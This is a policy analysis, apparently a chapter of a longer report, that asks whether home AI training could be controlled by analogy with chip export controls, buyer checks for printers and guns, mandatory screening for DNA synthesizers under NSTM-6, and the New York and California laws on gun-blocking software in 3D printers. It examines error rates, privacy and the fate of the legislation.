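Cloud rules could still be useful during the years before desktop training becomes practical. An individual who wants a lot of computing for a short time will usually find it cheaper to rent, as Karpathy did for the $73 version of GPT-2. So the first individuals to train a dangerous model might use rented machines. The 2024 proposal would have covered them only if they were foreign.

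### Smuggled data center chips

Export controls depend on customer screening, because a seller must know who will end up with a chip to tell whether the sale needs a license. The October 2022 controls require a license to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The smuggling cases described here involve data center chips, which companies usually buy in large numbers.

In June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, roughly estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That many H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed could together perform 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks.

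Prosecutors have dealt with only a small part of this trade. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At $26,000 each, that is about 6,000 chips. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over shipments that included about 400 A100s, an older Nvidia model.

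On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). The senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore.

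Smuggling does not by itself prove that Nvidia broke the rules, because a manufacturer can check its direct customers properly and still lose track of chips that those customers resell. The government has started to tighten the rules. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole in the chip controls, according to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026).

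Data center chips should be among the easier products to control by checking customers, because one company designs most of them and eight H100s cost more than $200,000. If tens of thousands of these chips can still reach buyers whom the law excludes, far more gaming cards probably would. Those failures would also do more damage, because someone training a model at home needs only one machine. China needs hundreds of thousands of chips to match the largest American data centers, so controls that stop most of the supply still slow it down.

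### Background checks for printers and guns

New York legislators have proposed checking the buyers of some 3D printers, which are cheap, general-purpose machines. New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A2228* (2025) would require shops to request a criminal history check on anyone buying a 3D printer that can make a gun or any part of one. The state would have fifteen business days to answer, and shops could not sell to anyone whose record would disqualify them from holding a gun license.

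The bill went to the Assembly's Codes Committee in January 2025 and was still there a year later. An earlier version from the 2023–2024 session did not become law. Most of the public comments on the Senate's website oppose the bill. Several commenters point out that almost any 3D printer can make some part of a gun, so the checks would cover schools, engineers and hobbyists. Others note that many New Yorkers already own printers or buy them from abroad. One commenter with a drug conviction from 15 years ago wrote that the law would prevent them from buying a printer for their son, who is interested in robotics.

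The model for such a bill is the background check that licensed gun dealers carry out under federal law. The buyer shows identification and fills in a form, and lying on the form is a crime. The dealer then contacts the FBI or a state agency, which searches criminal and other records and usually answers within minutes. If no answer comes within three business days, federal law generally allows the sale to go ahead. Under A2228, a New Yorker buying a printer could have waited longer than most Americans do when buying a rifle. The agencies refuse one or two gun buyers in a hundred, but some people with disqualifying records presumably never try to buy.

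Gun checks are quick because Congress has listed the kinds of people who may not own a gun, such as those convicted of a serious crime, and the agency only has to find out whether the buyer is one of them. It does not have to predict what the buyer will do. No such list exists for people who should not train AI models. A criminal record would be a poor substitute, because someone with the skill to train a dangerous model may have no record, and most people with a record have no interest in training such a model.

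Background checks on gun buyers also have a large gap. Federal law requires them for sales by licensed dealers, but not for most sales between private individuals. Some states require checks for private sales too. A legislature that wanted to check computer buyers would face the same choice between ignoring secondhand sales and regulating private sellers.

### How low prices weaken the checks

When a product becomes cheap, many more people buy it, but the number who mean harm may hardly change. Suppose 1,000 companies buy AI chips in bulk each year and ten of them have bad intentions. A check that catches 90 percent of the bad customers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones would flag about nineteen companies, nine of them correctly. Now suppose ten million people buy a powerful gaming card, and again ten have bad intentions. The same check would still catch nine, but it would also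 flag about 100,000 honest buyers. Investigators would have to look into roughly 11,000 people for each bad buyer they found.

The follow-up would be affordable. At half an hour per person, it would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 full-time employees for a year. But half an hour of questions would reveal little. The health department's warning signs for DNA orders include a home address, a personal credit card and no professional connection to the field. These details stand out when someone orders DNA from a dangerous pathogen, but they describe almost everyone who buys a gaming card. If a buyer says the card is for games, the answer is believable and nobody can check it.

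Sellers can learn more about the buyer of expensive hardware than about the buyer of a cheap machine. Someone who spends $200,000 on AI chips usually has an employer, investors or customers whom the seller can ask about. If the chips are going to a private house, the seller has good reason to wonder why, but a $2,500 purchase sent to the same address is unremarkable. Stores that sell gaming cards also have nobody on staff who could judge a research plan, whereas companies that sell synthetic DNA employ biologists.

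Resale undermines the check further, because an honest first buyer may sell to someone who was never checked. HHS recommends that anyone who passes on a benchtop synthesizer consider whether the new user has a legitimate purpose. A university laboratory might do that, but someone selling an old graphics card online almost certainly won't.

Low prices also make honest checking a larger share of a seller's costs. A careful review that costs $50 would add 0.2 percent to the cost of an H100, 2 percent to that of a $2,500 gaming card and 17 percent to that of a $300 3D printer. The DNA industry already faces this problem. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, Weathers (2025) warns that as DNA gets cheaper to make, screening takes up a growing share of suppliers' costs, which gives some a reason to drop it. The screening software costs little, according to Hovde and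 colleagues, but skilled people have to examine the doubtful orders.

Sellers who skip the checks can therefore charge less. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says that some DNA companies avoid screening to save money, and that the market favors them. Emily Leproust, chief executive of Twist Bioscience, has said that most DNA companies are good actors but some are not, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026). A malicious buyer needs to find only one company that doesn't screen.

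Even if most sellers screen their customers, a buyer may find one that doesn't by trying several. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets a goal that more than 80 percent of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers should screen both orders and customers by 2030. If exactly 80 percent did so, and a buyer tried sellers at random, the chance of reaching at least one that didn't would be 1 − 0.8ⁿ after n attempts, or 67 percent after five and 89 percent after ten. Sentinel Bio also wants to keep buyers from learning which sellers are lax. Without that information, each attempt carries some risk that a careful seller will report the buyer.

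A law requiring every seller to check would remove the advantage of not checking. Many DNA companies support one, partly for this reason. Hovde and colleagues cite a British analysis in which each pound spent on mandatory screening brought £3.50 in security benefits, though such a figure depends heavily on assumptions about how likely an attack is and how much screening reduces the risk. A large country can also influence sellers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, so a foreign supplier that refused to follow American rules would lose a lot of business.

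The same pressure would work on the few companies that make powerful chips, and on large retailers. It would have much less effect on the millions of private resellers, who have no business to lose. Even if every retailer complied fully, they would still need a way to tell a dangerous buyer from an ordinary one.

### Records as a deterrent

Supporters of customer screening reply that a seller's records are useful even when the check misses someone. In June 2026, scientists, AI developers, national security experts and former White House officials signed an *Open Letter* published by the biotechnology magazine GEN. It calls for a law requiring DNA suppliers to keep records as well as screen their customers, so that investigators can trace a threat to its source. The signatories add that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know someone could trace the order to them.

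This is plausible, though the letter offers no evidence of how many people it would deter. Records have helped investigators of chip smuggling. In the Texas case, they found more than $50 million in payments from China. Records can also reveal a pattern that no single seller would notice, such as one person buying a few machines from each of twenty shops. To find such patterns, the shops would have to send their records to a common database or let an agency search them.

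Tracing works best when the harmful object leads back to a sale. Police who recover a gun can use its serial number to find the dealer who first sold it. Biologists who find a synthetic pathogen can compare its DNA with suppliers' order records. A file of model weights has no serial number from the chips that trained it, and someone who downloads it can't tell whether it was trained in a data center or on a home computer. Sales records would help mainly after investigators had a suspect, by showing whether that person had bought suitable hardware.

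These checks would also intrude on customers' privacy. The health department advises DNA suppliers to focus on professional information and avoid prying into customers' personal lives. That is possible when most customers are laboratories, but a register of everyone who owns a fast computer would list almost entirely private individuals. A government could limit the intrusion by requiring records only for large purchases. Those records would help it find people who acquire many chips, but not someone who trains a model on one.

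## DNA synthesizers that must refuse unapproved jobs

If a seller can't tell a dangerous buyer from an ordinary one, the machine could check what its owner tries to make. In November 2026, the United States adopted a rule of this kind for benchtop DNA synthesizers.

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases or nucleotides, and their order carries genetic information. A synthesizer builds a chain in whatever order the user specifies. Biologists use synthetic DNA to study genes and develop vaccines and diagnostic tests. Laboratory synthesizers have existed since the 1980s, but for decades most researchers found it easier to order DNA from a company, which could screen the sequence before shipping.

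A benchtop machine removes the need for that outside supplier. The user enters a sequence and collects the DNA in the same room. The manufacturer can check the customer when it sells the machine, but it won't learn what the customer makes unless the machine reports back.

Carter, Yassif and Isaac (2023) interviewed more than 30 people from synthesizer companies, the wider biotechnology industry and biosecurity research for *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organization. At the time, benchtop machines could reliably make strands of only up to about 200 bases. They thought newer machines would very likely make pieces several thousand bases long within two to five years, still shorter than most viral genomes. Longer pieces would lower one hurdle to making a pathogen, but other serious ones would remain.

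Carter and colleagues wanted manufacturers to screen customers before a sale and keep verifying who used the machine afterward. Where feasible, the machine would also send each sequence to the manufacturer for screening before it made any DNA. They expected some users to resist, because privacy is one reason to make DNA in-house. They advised governments to issue voluntary guidance at once and to plan for binding rules within two years, by May 2025.

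The United States missed that date. Before the new policy, export controls were the only regulations that applied consistently to benchtop machines, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. These controls cover the more powerful synthesizers, and some manufacturers have reported violating them unwittingly.

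The market for benchtop synthesizers has kept growing. The health department's guidance (Federal Register, 2023) already described them as increasingly common in modern laboratories. In 2026, the French manufacturer DNA Script signed up a distributor to sell its Syntax machine throughout India, according to SelectScience's *DNA Script expands on-demand DNA synthesis in India*. Syntax makes single-stranded DNA, so its spread doesn't confirm the forecast of much longer double-stranded pieces by 2028. Very few people work on making these machines secure, and in November 2026 Monrad and colleagues wrote that, as far as they could tell, nobody did so full-time.

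### The American policy of November 2026

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also called NSTM-6, on November 5, 2026. According to NTI, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) and benchtop synthesizers from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

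Certification depends on a screener, a program or service that compares a requested sequence with sequences of concern, meaning those linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will maintain the list and the algorithm for deciding what belongs on it, and will verify the screeners. To become certified, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a verified screener, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

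The 2024 framework covered the sale of benchtop machines, while NSTM-6 also covers their use. A machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized. If it could start work whenever the screener raised no objection, a lost connection would have the same effect as an approval. NSTM-6 allows limited offline use, only under conditions that NIST has verified.

Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns that they cannot resolve. NIST will standardize the deadlines and procedures. It will also test both screeners and suppliers, partly by simulating attacks, instead of letting suppliers vouch for themselves. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a group of researchers and companies, had asked for something similar in June 2025. Mackelprang (2025), in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening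 elements of EO 14292*, proposed on its behalf that, from January 2026, federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers whose screening had passed an outside assessment.

NSTM-6 ties compliance to federal payments under the False Claims Act, which allows courts to award three times what the government lost to fraud. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against their whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to supervise purchases.

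The government will phase in these duties over 340 days, and they take full effect in October 2027. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting in *Science*. Endy also warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also welcomed the policy, but he found some of its key wording vague and expected the policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. The policy is only a month old, so there is no evidence yet of how often the machines will wrongly refuse or approve jobs.

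### Buyers outside the policy, and the laws that might reach them

NSTM-6 does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI notes that the government is supposed to apply it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but the policy has no way to enforce this. An amateur who buys a synthesizer for home use is therefore exempt, even though that person is the closest parallel to someone training an AI model on a desktop.

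The requirement could still reach some private buyers, because federally funded laboratories are such a large part of the market that a manufacturer may find it cheaper to build the refusal function into every machine than to make two versions. But a company that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. 王 reports that Esvelt hopes the policy will lead companies to screen everyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only inside the United States and only to new machines.

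NSTM-6 is also an executive policy, so a later president can change it, as Trump did with the 2024 framework. Trump's order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace that framework, and they missed the deadline by 15 months. Meanwhile, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, said it would follow the 2024 version, while other organizations paused, according to the Arms Control Association. The new policy calls for a review at least every four years and makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". If Congress does not fund the testing, suppliers may have no verified screener to use.

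Two bills in Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded science. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741. The bill would require every supplier that sells synthetic DNA to American customers to screen its orders, and would set up audits and adversarial tests to check compliance, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The bill would also order a review of the government's existing biosecurity powers.

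The House bill, H.R. 10197, also has sponsors from both parties. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on August 31 and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes them first. NTI wants the sponsors to combine them and aim for a law early in the next Congress. In NTI's preferred version, the Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year and review them every two years. The rules would cover resellers and makers of benchtop machines as well as companies that sell DNA.

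The Arms Control Association lists three similar bills from 2023 and 2024, none of which got past introduction. Some of the companies that the law would regulate now support it. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) says that leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed the open letter of June 2026, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The AI executives may support screening partly because it would make their models less dangerous without restricting the models.

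California has used its public universities' purchasing power in a similar way. Under a 2022 state law, the University of California issued guidance on buying gene synthesis products and equipment, and the two state university systems maintain a joint document on suppliers, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. This arrangement doesn't cover private buyers either.

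The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to it. Mehta and Hopkins argue that American rules could spread screening abroad even without a treaty, but the rules would put much more pressure on foreign suppliers if they covered every sale in the United States.

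### Whether screeners recognize dangerous DNA

Sequence screening software looks for close matches, a little like a plagiarism check. Private organizations developed the first such software for DNA companies in the mid-2000s, according to Epstein and colleagues. A match doesn't prove that an order is dangerous, because a harmless bacterium may share many genes with a deadly relative. Vaccine researchers also have good reasons to order DNA from the pathogens they are trying to stop.

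The Arms Control Association says that numerous existing tools identify sequences with 95 percent accuracy. A single accuracy figure can combine two different errors, missing a dangerous sequence and flagging a harmless one. If a laboratory ran 1,000 harmless jobs a year and its screener wrongly flagged 5 percent of them, the machine would refuse about one job a week. At 1 percent, it would refuse ten a year. Researchers who bought the machine for speed would soon lose patience with the higher rate, and some would look for a machine without a screener.

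Dangerous orders that screening misses are harder to count, because nobody notices most of them. A study led by Microsoft researchers found that existing screening procedures failed to catch some proteins of concern. The researchers worked with four DNA suppliers to improve the procedures before publishing, but the Arms Control Association considers the remaining risk significant. It also cites a 2024 warning from David Baker, a Nobel laureate in protein design, and the Harvard geneticist George Church that sequence screening alone may not be enough.

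Monrad and colleagues, who have long supported screening, say that technical advances in 2026 forced them to change their strategy. They think many current screening procedures may be inadequate against capable AI agents unless suppliers improve them. They remain optimistic about better screening tools but acknowledge that screening might eventually prove less robust than they had hoped. They want 90 percent of suppliers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests by 2030. NIST's testing should provide better evidence than suppliers' own assurances of whether they meet such a standard.

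A benchtop machine also has no employee on hand to look at an odd request and phone the customer. When its screener flags a job, the machine has to wait for someone elsewhere to review it. How well the control works therefore depends on how quickly qualified people can respond, especially if thousands of laboratories make their own DNA at all hours. Approving doubtful jobs to avoid delays would defeat the purpose of the rule.

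Imperfect screening is still worth having in biology, because obtaining the DNA is only part of the work. Someone who gets past it must still produce a working pathogen, and could fail or attract attention at each remaining step. An AI model, by contrast, is ready to use as soon as training ends. Someone could start using it to attack computer systems the same day, although making a biological weapon with its help would still require laboratory work.

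### What a training run offers a screener

A DNA screener needs an agreed list of dangerous items. Biologists can make one because they have studied many pathogens and toxins and know which stretches of DNA cause the harm. The list is never complete, and a federal policy putting one agency in charge of it came more than twenty years after the first commercial screening. Nobody has an equivalent list for AI training. New York's law defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, but a machine would need to recognize the risk from the code and data before training began.

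Operations are the easiest thing for a machine to count. Without analyzing a model, a computer could refuse to train it beyond a set number of operations unless it had permission. Such a limit might work while dangerous models took far more computing than anything else people did at home. But a top gaming card can perform roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second, so four hours of games a day would use up to 5 × 10²⁰ operations a year, about five times as many as it took to train the first AlphaFold. A limit low enough to catch small biological models would therefore also catch gamers, unless the machine could tell games from training.

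The training data would be more informative in some cases. If a model were trained mainly on genetic sequences, a screener could compare them with the list NIST keeps for DNA orders. A match would be a reason for someone to ask what the model was for, although many legitimate medical models would match too. A DNA screener can automatically approve an order that has no match, because that is good evidence the order is harmless. However, finding nothing suspicious in a large collection of text would be weak evidence about what a model trained on it could do.

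Training is slow, which gives an inspector one advantage. A machine could pause a 90-day run every week and submit the unfinished model for testing. The tester could then judge what the model can do instead of guessing from what went into it. But someone would have to run those tests for every home user with a large job. A model that passed could also become dangerous through later fine-tuning, perhaps on a different computer, whereas DNA that has passed a check keeps the same sequence unless someone alters it.

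Connecting computers to the screener would be easier than listing dangerous training jobs, because most home computers are already online. A gene of a thousand bases is about a kilobyte as text, while the 13 billion tokens that the example chip could use to fine-tune a large model in 90 days would be about 50 gigabytes. Uploading that over a home connection at 20 megabits per second would take around six hours, a small delay for a run that lasts months.

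People would object more to the loss of privacy and the risk of failures. A person's training data might include private messages, medical records or a company's trade secrets. Cryptography can partly solve the privacy problem for DNA. SecureDNA, a free screening service, compares sequences in encrypted form, so the customer's order isn't revealed to the service. This works because the comparison is simple and the sequences to look for are known in advance.

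Dependence on a remote service would also create a new way for many computers to fail at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines and hospitals. If every powerful graphics card needed permission to work, an outage at the screening service could cause similar disruption. Limiting the requirement to large training jobs would reduce the damage, but the machine would then have to identify those jobs reliably on its own.

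This kind of control would be easier to apply to the supply of AI chips, because a government could require changes to most new machines by dealing with the few companies that design the chips. DNA synthesizer makers are also few enough to regulate, and they have more influence over customers after the sale because many machines need the manufacturer's own chemicals. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, earlier American guidance told manufacturers to sell these supplies only to legitimate users, even if the buyer had not been checked when acquiring the machine. A manufacturer can therefore influence a customer for years, whereas a graphics card needs only electricity to keep working. Chip companies have some influence through software updates, but owners can usually do without them.

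NSTM-6 also works through federal grants, and a person training a model with their own money has no grant to lose. To make desktop computers refuse unapproved training, a government would have to regulate every manufacturer and seller directly, as the pending bills would do for DNA. It would also need a workable test for dangerous training jobs before it could specify what the computers must refuse.

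## 3D printers that must recognize gun parts

In 2026, New York and California passed laws that could put a similar check inside most new 3D printers. The federal rule for DNA synthesizers covers only buyers with government funding, but the printer laws would apply to almost anyone, including people who print at home. That makes them the nearest precedent for a check built into home computers. No printer has to comply yet, because both legislatures left it to experts to decide whether such a check is feasible.

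The legal term for such a check is "blocking technology." New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), the text of section 837-aa of the state's Executive Law, defines it as hardware, software or firmware that can keep a printer from starting any job until a "firearms blueprint detection algorithm" has examined the file. Like the synthesizers, the printer needs approval for each job, which it gets only if the algorithm determines that the file would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part.

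Printing usually starts with a digital model of an object. A program called a slicer divides the model into horizontal layers and converts them into code, which the printer's firmware turns into movements. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026), an analysis of the California bill, describes two places to check for gun parts. A manufacturer could build the check into the firmware, which would examine the code it receives, or the printer could accept jobs only from approved slicers, which would examine the model first. Checking the model is probably easier, because the slicer has the whole shape and the firmware has only a long list of movements.

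In either place, the software would compare the design with a library of gun parts and reject it if it was too similar to one of them. One method compares shapes, dimensions and other structural features, according to Lieb (2026), an Associated Press report on the New York law. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, likened the idea to a phone app that identifies a tree from a photograph.

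New York has authorized its Division of Criminal Justice Services to build the library, which may include scans of guns that police have seized. The division would share it with printer manufacturers, software vendors and other experts. Since the library would be a large collection of gun designs, the division must guard against misuse and forbid users from publishing its contents. California had to make an exception to its restrictions on sharing gun files so that developers could build and test the filters.

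### New York's timetable

Under New York's law, signed on May 27, 2026, state agencies must convene a working group within 90 days of the law taking effect, with experts in 3D printing, AI, digital security, firearms regulation and product safety. The group then has a year to recommend minimum standards for the detection software and safeguards against circumventing it. The division has nine months after that to write the rules. A ban on selling printers without blocking technology begins one year after the rules come out, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 396-EEEE*. If the law took effect on the day it was signed and each step took all the time allowed, the ban would begin in late May 2029.

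New York's definition of a 3D printer includes computer-controlled machines that carve objects out of solid material, while California's covers only machines that build objects up in layers. New York's ban would exempt only buyers who have both a state gunsmith license and a federal firearms license, and they would first need written permission from the attorney general. Schools, hospitals and factories would have to buy printers with the filter. The attorney general could ask a court to stop unlawful sales and make sellers return the money, and anyone harmed by a violation could sue. A member of the gun industry would also owe $5,000 for each unlawful sale.

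However, all of this depends on the working group. If the group concludes that blocking technology is not technologically feasible, the division doesn't have to write rules until the group decides otherwise, and the one-year countdown to the sales ban doesn't start without those rules. The law sets no date for the group to reconsider, and it doesn't define "feasible". Software that recognizes well-known gun designs certainly seems possible, but whether it is feasible to put a filter in every printer depends on how many harmless jobs the group will let it refuse, and the legislature gave no figure.

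### How California lost its deadlines

California's AB 2047 began with fixed dates. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in February 2026, and CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), which collects the bill's versions and the legislature's analyses, shows how the dates slipped and then disappeared:

| Step | February version | June version | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State publishes standards for detection software | July 2027 | September 2028 | Within two years of finding that a suitable industry standard exists |
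| Manufacturers attest that their printers comply | July 2028 | March 2029 | Only if the state chooses to require it |
| State publishes a list of printers with attestations | September 2028 | June 2029 | No list required |
| Sales ban begins | March 2029 | December 2029 | One year after the state publishes its standards |

The industry standard for blocking technology must come from ASTM International, a private organization that publishes technical standards, and must demonstrate that the technology is feasible. Starting no later than July 1, 2027, California's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published such a standard. If ASTM hasn't published one by July 1, 2029, the department no longer has to check, and the sales ban may never begin.

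Bauer-Kahan's statement in the final Assembly analysis still describes the original plan and doesn't explain the change, but legislative staff had given two practical reasons for it. Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047* (2026), written for a hearing on June 30, called the department's timetable "very aggressive". The committee's staff could not find any existing performance standard for this kind of software, and they doubted that the department had the technical skill to write one, or even to judge whether ASTM's standard met the bill's requirements. They had also heard that ASTM would not publish its standard until a few months before the September 2028 deadline, so they suggested giving the department more time.

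The other reason was money. The Senate Appropriations Committee expected major costs in the 20 months before that deadline and the 15 months after it, and said the department would have to hire staff and find outside expertise. On August 13, the committee approved the bill with two sets of amendments. Bauer-Kahan's amendments made the state wait for ASTM, and the committee's removed the enforcement provisions, including civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and a right for people harmed by a violation to sue. The final act makes it unlawful to sell a printer without the filter once the ban begins, but sets no penalty.

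*California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026), from the 3D printing news site Fabbaloo, offers a more cynical explanation, which it labels as speculation. It suggests that senators knew the filter wouldn't work but didn't want to vote against a gun safety bill, so they left ASTM to kill it. The staff's doubts about cost and expertise are enough to explain the change, though they don't rule out political motives.

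The legislature passed the amended bill on August 31. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 26 and announced it the same day in *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (Governor of California, 2026). Morales reported in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (2026) that ASTM had still not written the standard and that the law exempts printers people already own.

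Opponents of the law think ASTM will never issue the standard. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, argues that it won't because reliable detection is impossible. Senate staff, however, heard in June that the standard would be published in 2028. If ASTM published in mid-2028 and the department used its full two years, the ban would begin in about mid-2031, a year and a half later than in the June version. ASTM's committees usually include manufacturers, so companies that would have to pay for the filter may have a say in whether the standard is issued.

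### Why shape is a poor guide to use

A gene's DNA sequence largely determines what it does, so a close match to a toxin gene is good evidence of danger. The shape of a plastic part is much weaker evidence, because harmless objects can have similar shapes. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told Lieb that a filter might confuse harmless pipes with gun parts, or an S-shaped wall hanger with a part that turns a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun. *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) raises the same concern about ordinary machine parts.

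The legal definitions make the task harder because they refer to people's intentions. New York's list of illegal parts includes any part "designed and intended" for converting a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun. California's definition of an unfinished gun frame includes an item marketed to the public for use as one. A judge can look at advertisements and messages to decide what a part is for, but a printer has only the file. It also can't tell whether the user has a license to make guns.

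A filter can score each file by its similarity to known gun parts and block files that score above a set limit. Lowering the limit blocks more gun parts, but also more harmless objects such as pipes and brackets. Better software can reduce both missed gun parts and wrongly blocked objects, but when a harmless object and a gun part have nearly the same shape, no limit will block one and allow the other.

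Gun parts are also probably a tiny share of what people print, which makes false alarms a bigger problem than they first appear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in one state print 10 million objects a year and 1,000 of them are gun parts. The table shows what three imaginary filter settings would do:

| Setting | Gun parts blocked | Gun parts missed | Harmless jobs blocked | Share of blocked jobs that are gun parts |
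|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 1% | 950 | 50 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Medium: catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 800 | 200 | about 10,000 | 7% |
| Lenient: catches 60%, wrongly blocks 0.01% | 600 | 400 | about 1,000 | 38% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. If b is the share of all jobs that are gun parts, c the share of gun parts that the filter catches and w the share of harmless jobs that it wrongly blocks, then the share of blocked jobs that really are gun parts is

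cb / (cb + w(1 − b)).

When b is as small as one in 10,000, the result depends mostly on w. The strict filter blocks just 1 percent of harmless jobs, but harmless jobs are so common that they make up more than 99 percent of the jobs it blocks.

The strict setting might still be tolerable for most owners, since the filter would wrongly block an average of two prints a year for someone who printed 200 objects. But the errors would affect some owners much more than others, and a plumber who prints pipe fittings or a theater that prints replica weapons might run into the filter every week. California's final law exempts printers used only for making film and theater props, but New York's does not.

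A person could review the refusals, though neither statute requires it. Reviewing the strict filter's 101,000 blocked jobs at ten minutes each would take eight or nine full-time employees. But the reviewer would have to judge the same ambiguous shape that the software blocked and, as with gaming cards, could rarely check the user's explanation.

The June version of AB 2047 required the state to set acceptable rates for both kinds of error and barred it from demanding that software catch every gun file. The final law leaves the rates to ASTM and the Department of Justice. Nobody can say which row of the table a real filter would resemble until someone publishes a test on a realistic mix of print jobs.

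### The case for the filter and the case against it

Everytown for Gun Safety, the advocacy group that sponsored the California bill, argues that most existing laws apply too late because they punish people for making or selling untraceable guns, while a filter could stop the printing itself. Its examples include teenagers whom police caught making guns at home that they were too young to buy. Brady, another gun control group, says printers that can make critical gun parts now cost as little as $250 and anyone can find design files online. Both groups say the filtering technology already exists and manufacturers only need to install it.

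This argument is strongest for impulsive or unskilled users. A filter that recognized only the most popular designs could still stop a 16-year-old who had downloaded one, even if it did little against an experienced gunmaker. Everytown's *California legislature passes groundbreaking legislation to stop 3D printed guns* lists a wide range of supporters, including the city of Los Angeles, the California Police Chiefs Association and the California Medical Association.

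Companies that sell shape-matching software agree that it is ready. "Geometric search is mature, it's deployed," Julian Chultarsky of Physna, an Ohio company that develops it, told Lieb. Physna would gain customers if printers had to include such software, but the claim is plausible for the software's usual purpose, which is helping manufacturers find similar parts in their own catalogs. An engineer looks through those results and ignores the bad matches, whereas a printer would act on a bad match without anyone checking it.

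The EFF objects even to a filter that works as intended. Mir calls it a censorship algorithm that would block "a lot of lawful speech", and says that sending designs to an online service for checking would endanger people's artistic and commercial work. A coalition of technology and civil rights groups raised a similar concern with the Senate Committee on Public Safety. It argued that printers have too little computing power to do the comparison themselves, so manufacturers would have to do it on remote servers and could see everything their customers print, from medical devices to protest equipment. The coalition also pointed out that making guns without a license is already illegal in California.

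The size of the privacy problem depends on where the check runs. If the software ran on the user's computer as part of the slicer, the user's design could stay there, but millions of computers would need a copy of the library of gun designs, or some compressed version of it. The encryption that protects customers' orders in DNA screening would be harder to use here because the software has to judge whether two shapes are roughly alike.

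Printer makers have taken less consistent positions. Prusa USA, part of a large manufacturer of hobby printers, opposed the California bill, as did the retailer MatterHackers and several small aerospace companies. The Association of 3D Printing supported both states' legislation, yet its executive chairman, Bill Decker, told Lieb that "it's not going to work" and called it mainly a political statement. Makers of expensive industrial printers had stayed out of the argument, according to Fabbaloo, presumably because earlier versions exempted many of their customers. The August amendments removed that exemption. The makers' main commercial worry is probably cost. The California Rifle & Pistol Association also warned that testing and certification would raise prices and hurt small businesses.

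The National Rifle Association (NRA) considers making one's own guns an American tradition that the Second Amendment protects, so it would object more to a filter that worked perfectly than to one that failed. The NRA also argues that the rules would restrict only people who obey the law, and that making manufacturers install state-approved filters violates freedom of speech. Legislative staff thought a court was unlikely to strike the bill down under the Second Amendment. They were less sure about the First Amendment, because courts disagree about when computer code counts as speech.

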